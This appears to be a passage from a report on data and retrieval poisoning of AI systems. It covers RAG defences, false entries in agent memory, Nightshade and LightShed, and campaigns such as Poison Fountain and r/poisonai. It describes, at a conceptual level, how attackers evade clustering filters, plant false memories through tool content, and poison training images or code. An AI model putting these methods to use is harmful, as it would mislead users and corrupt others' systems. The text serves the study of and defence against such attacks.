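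Jiao and colleagues first split the five planted passages into groups of three and two with different meanings. GuardRAG still removed 99% of the planted passages, so the groups can't have been far enough apart. A stronger attacker wrote 15 candidates and used feedback from the filter to choose the five that clustered least. GuardRAG then removed 72% of the planted passages, and the attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without a defence. GuardRAG deletes only one group per question, so an attacker with two well-separated groups of three would keep one of them. One or two planted passages on their own are too few for it to delete.

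A filter based on similarity can also delete correct passages, because honest sources often agree. When Jiao and colleagues filled the collection with reworded versions of correct passages and planted no poison, GuardRAG deleted 36% of the fetched passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Dozens of newspapers rewriting the same news agency story would produce a similar collection. This is a serious problem because agreement between sources is usually a reason to believe them.

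### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, described in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), has the model answer the question separately from each retrieved passage and then combines the answers, so it doesn't need to judge similarity. It adapts Deep Partition Aggregation, in which models trained on separate parts of a training set vote, to retrieved passages. A planted passage can spoil the answer drawn from it but can't influence how the model reads the other passages.

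For a multiple-choice question, the combination is a simple vote. Suppose the system fetches ten passages and the attacker can plant one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked honest passage. If five of the remaining nine support 1958, three support 1962 and one gives no answer, the planted passage can only bring the vote to five against four. In general, no attack with k′ planted passages can change the result if, among the top k − k′ honest passages,

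votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

Free-text answers need another step because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "1958" and "it opened in 1958". RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the surviving keywords without seeing the passages again. To work out a guarantee, Xiang and colleagues sort the keywords into those that will survive whatever the attacker does, those that can't survive, and those that might. They generate a final answer for every combination of the keywords that might survive. If all these answers are correct, no single planted passage can make the system's answer wrong.

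Xiang and colleagues' defence could guarantee correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions when one passage out of ten was planted, depending on the model, dataset and version of the method. These guarantees hold even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. In tests, actual attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time.

The guarantee has several conditions:

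- Useful honest passages must outnumber planted ones. This is stricter than an honest majority, because many fetched passages don't contain the answer. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% don't, which would leave three useful passages out of ten, so three planted ones could be enough to defeat the vote. With five of ten planted, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee nothing.
- One passage must be enough to answer the question. HotpotQA's questions often require facts from two, and in Zhou and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B and no attack, RobustRAG lowered accuracy on it from 71% to 54%.
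- The person computing the guarantee needs the clean passages and the correct answer. It measures how well the method works on a test set, but can't tell a user whether a particular live answer is safe.

Answering from each passage separately also takes longer. Xiang and colleagues measured 1.2 to 3.7 times the usual time per question, and Zhou and colleagues measured about 12 times.

Planted passages must support the same false answer to win RobustRAG's vote, so varying their wording doesn't help the attacker. Outnumbering the clean passages does help, and the attack succeeded 83% of the time in Zhou and colleagues' test when all five passages were planted. Clustering has nearly the opposite weakness, so it could make sense to use it first to remove tight groups and then vote on the remaining passages. Against a single planted passage, voting was more dependable than clustering in Zhurekbay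 and colleagues' tests. With GPT-5.2, it reduced the success rate of planted instructions from at least 91% to between 12% and 36%.

### False entries in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes from earlier sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such notes, describes the process with two steps. After session t, the agent updates its memory M from the transcript τ, and before the next session it looks up whatever seems relevant to the new request x:

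Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ), then cₜ₊₁ = ρ(Mₜ, xₜ₊₁)

U is the writing step, ρ is the lookup, and c is what the agent recalls. In the benchmark, the attacker changes only content that a tool returns during one session, such as the text of a web page. That text becomes part of the transcript, so the agent may write it into memory and recall it later. The attacker doesn't need to change the user's requests or any later tool result. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) explains that prompt injection usually stops working when the conversation ends, but a planted memory can resurface weeks later.

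Getting an assistant to store a false memory can be very easy. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents, web pages and code repositories to make assistants store invented facts about their users. The assistants stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. A stored memory does harm only if the assistant later recalls it and acts on it, but this could happen in any of many later conversations. If an assistant had a 10% chance of recalling the memory in each conversation, the chance of recalling it at least once in 20 conversations would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

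Some early attacks were easier to stop. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), one of them needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simple duplicate removal would prevent. *MemPoison* (2026) describes a later attack whose planted memories survive the agent's own selection of what to keep and remain effective despite perplexity filters and paraphrasing. An unrelated benchmark, also called *MemPoison* (2026), tested checks that inspect each entry as the agent writes it. These checks were much less effective against attacks more complex than a single false entry, such as those that combined several entries or lay dormant until a certain context came up, because each entry could look harmless on its own.

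*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that setting an agent to store a lot in memory and recall it often makes the memory useful on long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. Existing defences against prompt injection only partly covered attacks on memory.

Real incidents are harder to establish than laboratory results. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* cites a report on "AI recommendation poisoning", the manipulation of AI memory for profit. *When Agents Remember Too Much* cites recent cases of people manipulating Meta's customer-support agents with false information, but such manipulation can happen within one conversation, without stored memory. For retrieval, Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which ChatGPT fetched compromised code from GitHub and someone lost about $2,500.

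### Limiting the damage from a stored entry

Since checks on content miss some false entries, an owner can also limit what those entries can do, for example by labelling every memory with its source. An agent could then use a note from a web page as background but not as a reason to make a payment, and could give more weight to a note that the user typed. The agent has to keep the label when it writes to memory, a step in which agents often summarise and merge notes. If a web page falsely states that the user prefers a certain bank, and the agent records only "prefers this bank", the claim looks like the user's own statement.

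Expiry dates limit how long an entry can do harm. If the entry that an assistant recalls in one conversation out of ten expired after seven conversations, the chance of recalling it at least once would fall from 88% to 52%. The agent must keep the original date when it rewrites a note, or each use could extend a false memory's life. Expiry also deletes useful facts, so an owner might apply it only to notes from outside sources.

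Separate memory stores limit how far a poisoned entry can spread. If each user has their own store, a document that poisons one user's memory can't affect another user's assistant. Keeping notes from web browsing apart from those used for email or payments also limits the spread within one account, but the agent then can't carry useful information between those tasks.

### Tracing and deleting a poisoned passage

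Deleting a planted passage stops it from affecting new answers. To make such passages easier to find, a RAG system can log which passages it fetches for each answer, so someone investigating a false answer has five or ten passages to read instead of millions of documents. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to trace the false answer to the exact characters responsible within a passage. After deleting the passage, the owner can search for similar ones or for others from the same account.

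Someone still has to notice the false answer first. Zou and colleagues point out that models make mistakes for many other reasons, so checking the passages behind every error would take a long time. If the system searches the live web, its owner can block a page but can't remove it. If an agent copied the claim into its memory before the owner deleted the passage, it will keep repeating the claim until someone deletes that entry too.

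## Public campaigns to poison AI training data

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison into a training set or document store themselves. People who run a public campaign have much less control. Their campaign changes a trained model only if someone publishes the poison, a developer's crawler collects it, and training on it alters the model's behaviour. News reports often treat evidence that poison was published as evidence that it changed a model. They also confuse training with live search, in which a chatbot repeats a page it has just fetched without any change to its weights.

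### Nightshade

Nightshade is a free program that artists use to alter their pictures before posting them online. It targets text-to-image models, which learn from captioned pictures to draw whatever a user describes. After training on enough altered pictures of dogs, such a model might draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. The paper *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents the tool as a deterrent. Artists can ask AI companies not to use their work, but they can't enforce the request or check whether a company has complied. If unlicensed pictures might damage a model, companies have a reason to pay for licensed ones.

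The program looks for a small change δ to a picture x that makes an image model represent it like a picture xᵃ of something else:

minimise ‖F(x + δ) − F(xᵃ)‖², with the visible change kept below a set limit

Here F is the part of the model that turns a picture into a representation. The altered picture still looks like a dog and has a correct caption, so this is clean-label poisoning. The attack also needs no trigger, because the ordinary word "dog" is enough to produce the wrong picture.

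Large training sets give less protection against poisoning than their size suggests. The effect of altered dog pictures, for example, depends mainly on how many clean pictures of dogs and similar animals are in the set. Shan and colleagues found that more than 92% of the concepts they examined in LAION-Aesthetic, a set of about 600 million pictures, each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000 pictures.

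The tests used one model trained from scratch on a million pictures and three existing models, each updated with 100,000 new pictures. An attack counted as successful if an image classifier no longer recognised the requested subject in the model's output. The success rate was 70% to 80% with 50 poisoned pictures and above 84% with 200. With clean models, the classifier failed to recognise the subject less than 8% of the time. A cruder attack, which paired pictures with the wrong captions, needed at least five times as many poisoned pictures.

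The damage spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" also affected "puppy" and "husky". Poison prepared with one model worked on the others in 72% to 90% of cases. A model poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones.

Few poisoned pictures are needed partly because the updates are small. If about 0.1% of captions mention dogs, as in LAION-Aesthetic, a random set of 100,000 pictures contains about 100 dog pictures, so adding 100 poisoned ones would make half of the new dog pictures poisoned. In the tests that trained a model from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures of related subjects, and averaged 2% of it. At that rate, poisoning a concept with 240,000 clean pictures would take about 4,800 poisoned ones, though this is a rough estimate because Shan and colleagues didn't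 train a model from scratch at that scale. By contrast, Souly and colleagues needed a near-constant number of documents for text backdoors.

The most dramatic result took far more poisoned pictures. Shan and colleagues attacked 250 concepts at once with 100 pictures each, and these 25,000 pictures made up a fifth of the data used to update the model. The model then got worse at drawing everything, including subjects they had not targeted. By two standard measures, it did worse than an image generator from 2017.

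### LightShed

Shan and colleagues assumed that a developer trying to filter out the poison would have a copy of Nightshade. One filter they tested looked for pictures with an unusually high training loss, another for captions that didn't match their pictures, and a third for unusual gradients, but none learned from examples of Nightshade's output. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) took the more direct approach of running Nightshade on many pictures and training a detector on the results.

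| Filter | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| High training loss | 47% | 10% |
| Caption doesn't match picture | 47% | 10% |
| Unusual gradients | below 32% | 10% |
| LightShed | 99.98% | 0% |

The caption filter caught 89% of the cruder attack's pictures at the same false positive rate, but deleting everything it flagged lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than 4%. Writing new captions with another model didn't help much either, because that model also labeled the picture a dog.

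LightShed depends on the alterations having a recognisable structure. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the procedure, and its account can be put in three steps:

1. A network trained on clean and altered versions of the same pictures learns to ignore what a picture shows and reconstruct only the alteration, δ̂.
2. The program computes the entropy of δ̂, a measure of how much information it contains. If the entropy is above a threshold, it flags the picture.
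3. It subtracts the reconstruction, x − δ̂, to get something close to the original picture.

Even if LightShed's true false positive rate were one in 100,000, it would wrongly flag only 10,000 pictures in a clean set of a billion, and a developer could delete that many with little loss. The more important limit is that the detector learned from existing tools. Foerster and colleagues found that one model could recognise alterations made by several tools, but a new tool designed to evade it would be a harder test.

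*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can remove protective alterations without first being trained on examples of them, so a developer may not need a specialised detector.

When Nightshade's developers released the tool in January 2024, they warned that AI companies would probably find ways around it, according to MediaNama (2024). They also argued in their paper that a good detector would still serve artists, because an AI company that discarded every altered picture would be doing what the artists wanted. But LightShed can clean the pictures, so the company can train on them instead of discarding them. After LightShed appeared, Shan told MIT Technology Review that he still regarded tools like Nightshade as a deterrent, and that most artists understood they were temporary. Foerster, quoted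 by the University of Cambridge, said that artists should know they are still at risk and that she hoped the work would lead to better protection.

There is plenty of evidence that artists use these tools. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, and the LightShed project page lists 8.8 million total downloads of Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style. Downloads don't show how many altered pictures are online, though, or how many a crawler has collected. Shan confirmed to The Markup (2023) that the method can't affect pictures that companies have already scraped. In the published experiments, the researchers had poisoned all the damaged models themselves.

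### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links on their pages that lead AI crawlers to code containing logic errors and other bugs. The organisers hope this code will damage language models that train on it. According to Red Hot Cyber, five people are involved, and some of them work for large American AI companies. That detail comes from an anonymous organiser who spoke to The Register.

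The organisers of Poison Fountain state on the project's website that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). This aim goes well beyond protecting copyright. They don't think regulation can do this, because the technology is already available around the world.

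The experiment by Souly and colleagues encouraged the campaigners, but its result may not help them much. Its 250 documents all taught one response to one trigger. Varied bugs have no common trigger, and a model will also see a lot of working code for similar tasks. Making a model worse at programming in general is closer to an availability attack, which usually requires poisoning a large share of the data. A single mistake repeated across many files might have more effect.

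A developer who knows about the project can also have its crawler skip the links if they lead to a few known addresses. This is harder if website owners copy the code onto their own domains, but the developer can still run some of the code against tests. Checking only whether a program runs would miss many logic errors.

Poison Fountain published faulty code. Landymore reported in January that nobody yet knew how many websites would take part or how easily AI companies could filter the code out. A server log could record that a crawler had fetched a file, but not whether the file had reached a training set.

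The main objection to such campaigns is that they may harm people other than their targets. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that models used by hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower datasets and have fewer security checks than the large commercial ones. If so, the companies the organisers are targeting would be the best protected. Faulty code could also end up in software used by people who have never chosen to use AI. Organisers who believe that AI endangers everyone may think these harms are justified, but that argument holds only if the poison slows AI development, and there is no evidence yet that it does. The objection is weaker for Nightshade, which affects only models trained on the altered pictures and the people who use those models.

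### The president and the rabies story

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which puts an AI-written answer above the search results, showed users a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) connects the error with r/poisonai, a Reddit community whose members post absurd claims and pretend to believe them. A popular claim was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies, and in a later version he had bitten Trump.

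The community began in January 2026 and had about 45,000 members by June. The Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* says the community aims to show how readily AI models present false information as fact. Unlike Poison Fountain's organisers, its members seem mainly to want to make fun of the industry.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), Search Assist cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, not Reddit. Anyone who opened r/poisonai could see from the other posts that the story was a joke, but the WKNA49 article presented it as news. A filter that blocked the Reddit community by name would therefore have missed the false article that Search Assist cited.

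Live search explains the error without any change to a model. DuckDuckGo says Search Assist scans the web for relevant pages and writes a short answer from them. The timing also supports this explanation. The false story gave 7 June as the date of death, and reports of the answer appeared by 25 June. Dellinger lists the outside models that DuckDuckGo's AI tools use, and at least three of them (Claude 4.5 Haiku, Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-120b) came out in 2025, before r/poisonai existed.

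Several accounts still describe the incident as if a model had learned the story in training. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor refers to poisoned training data, and AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's language model "absorbed" the claim. DuckDuckGo said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the answer and planned further updates. The distinction matters because correcting one search result would not remove the claim from the weights of a model that had learned it in training.

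The wording of the question may have contributed. A published screenshot shows the search "when did trump die of rabies", which falsely assumes that he did. Few reliable pages discuss this claim, so a search for those words will mostly find the joke, copies of it and unrelated stories about rabies.

In an earlier stunt that caused similar confusion, a journalist published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. They almost certainly found the page by searching, because a day is far too short for a company to collect a page, train a model on it and release the model. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* nevertheless presented this as a case of poisoned training data.

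Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the community is "clearly satire". It also said that its systems block 23 million views of spam a day and had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. Those systems look for coordinated fake behaviour, and Reddit has decided that this community doesn't break its rules, so the systems don't protect AI companies from it.

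### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites are awkward to use and attract few readers, so the group suggested that they might be meant for crawlers that collect text for AI models, though nobody has openly declared the network to be an attack on AI.

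NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the effect in March 2025. It chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each one to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of the 450 answers and linked to the network's articles in 56 (12%).

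Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got very different results later that year, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation. About 8% referred to pro-Kremlin disinformation sites, and most of those answers described the source as unverified or disputed.

The choice of questions could produce much of this difference. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 25% of answers to questions that assume the claim is true, and 70% of answers to requests for an article promoting it. An audit that uses all three equally would find an average of 33%, while one that uses only neutral questions would find 5%. Both figures would be correct, but the lower one would be a better guide to what an ordinary user sees, and the higher one to how the chatbot could help a propagandist.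 A chatbot might also write the promotional article without having processed any of the network's pages.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the references to data voids, subjects with little reliable coverage. A search about a famous false claim will probably find several fact-checks along with any page from the network, but the network may have published the only pages that mention an invented incident in a small town. An audit that includes more obscure claims will therefore find more repetition, even if the chatbots handle sources equally well. The two audits also covered different chatbots a few months apart, so question choice and data voids may not explain the whole gap.

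In this case there is good evidence that the pages were published. The links in the answers prove that search systems had collected some of them, and suggest that those answers came from live search. An answer with no link could reflect training, search or the chatbot's tendency to accept the question's premise, and neither audit was designed to distinguish between these causes.

### What would show that a model had changed

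A researcher could test whether a campaign had affected a model through its training data by turning off web search and asking about a claim that only the campaign had made. If the model repeated the claim and a version trained before the campaign did not, that would be fairly strong evidence of an effect. The question would have to be neutral, since models often answer as if a false assumption in the question were true. Open-weight models are the easiest to test because anyone can run them without a search tool. News reports on the DuckDuckGo incident mention no such test.

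Poison Fountain would be harder to assess this way, because it plants varied errors instead of one recognisable claim. A newer model might write worse code for many reasons, and an AI company would probably notice a large decline and fix it before release. Nightshade is easier to assess in principle, because an affected model would confuse particular subjects. But an outsider would need to know which subjects artists had targeted and what the model drew before.

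AI companies have published little about how well their checks catch data poisoned by these campaigns. Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing, but their paper doesn't report what the companies did. TechRadar says, without giving a source, that AI companies filter, clean and review their data. Companies' documents tend to be general. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 mentions removing duplicates and classifying data, but it gives no detection rate for poisoned text. Companies have some reason to keep the details private, because a published filter is easier to evade. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a campaign failed because a filter caught the poison, a crawler never collected it, or there was too little of it to matter.
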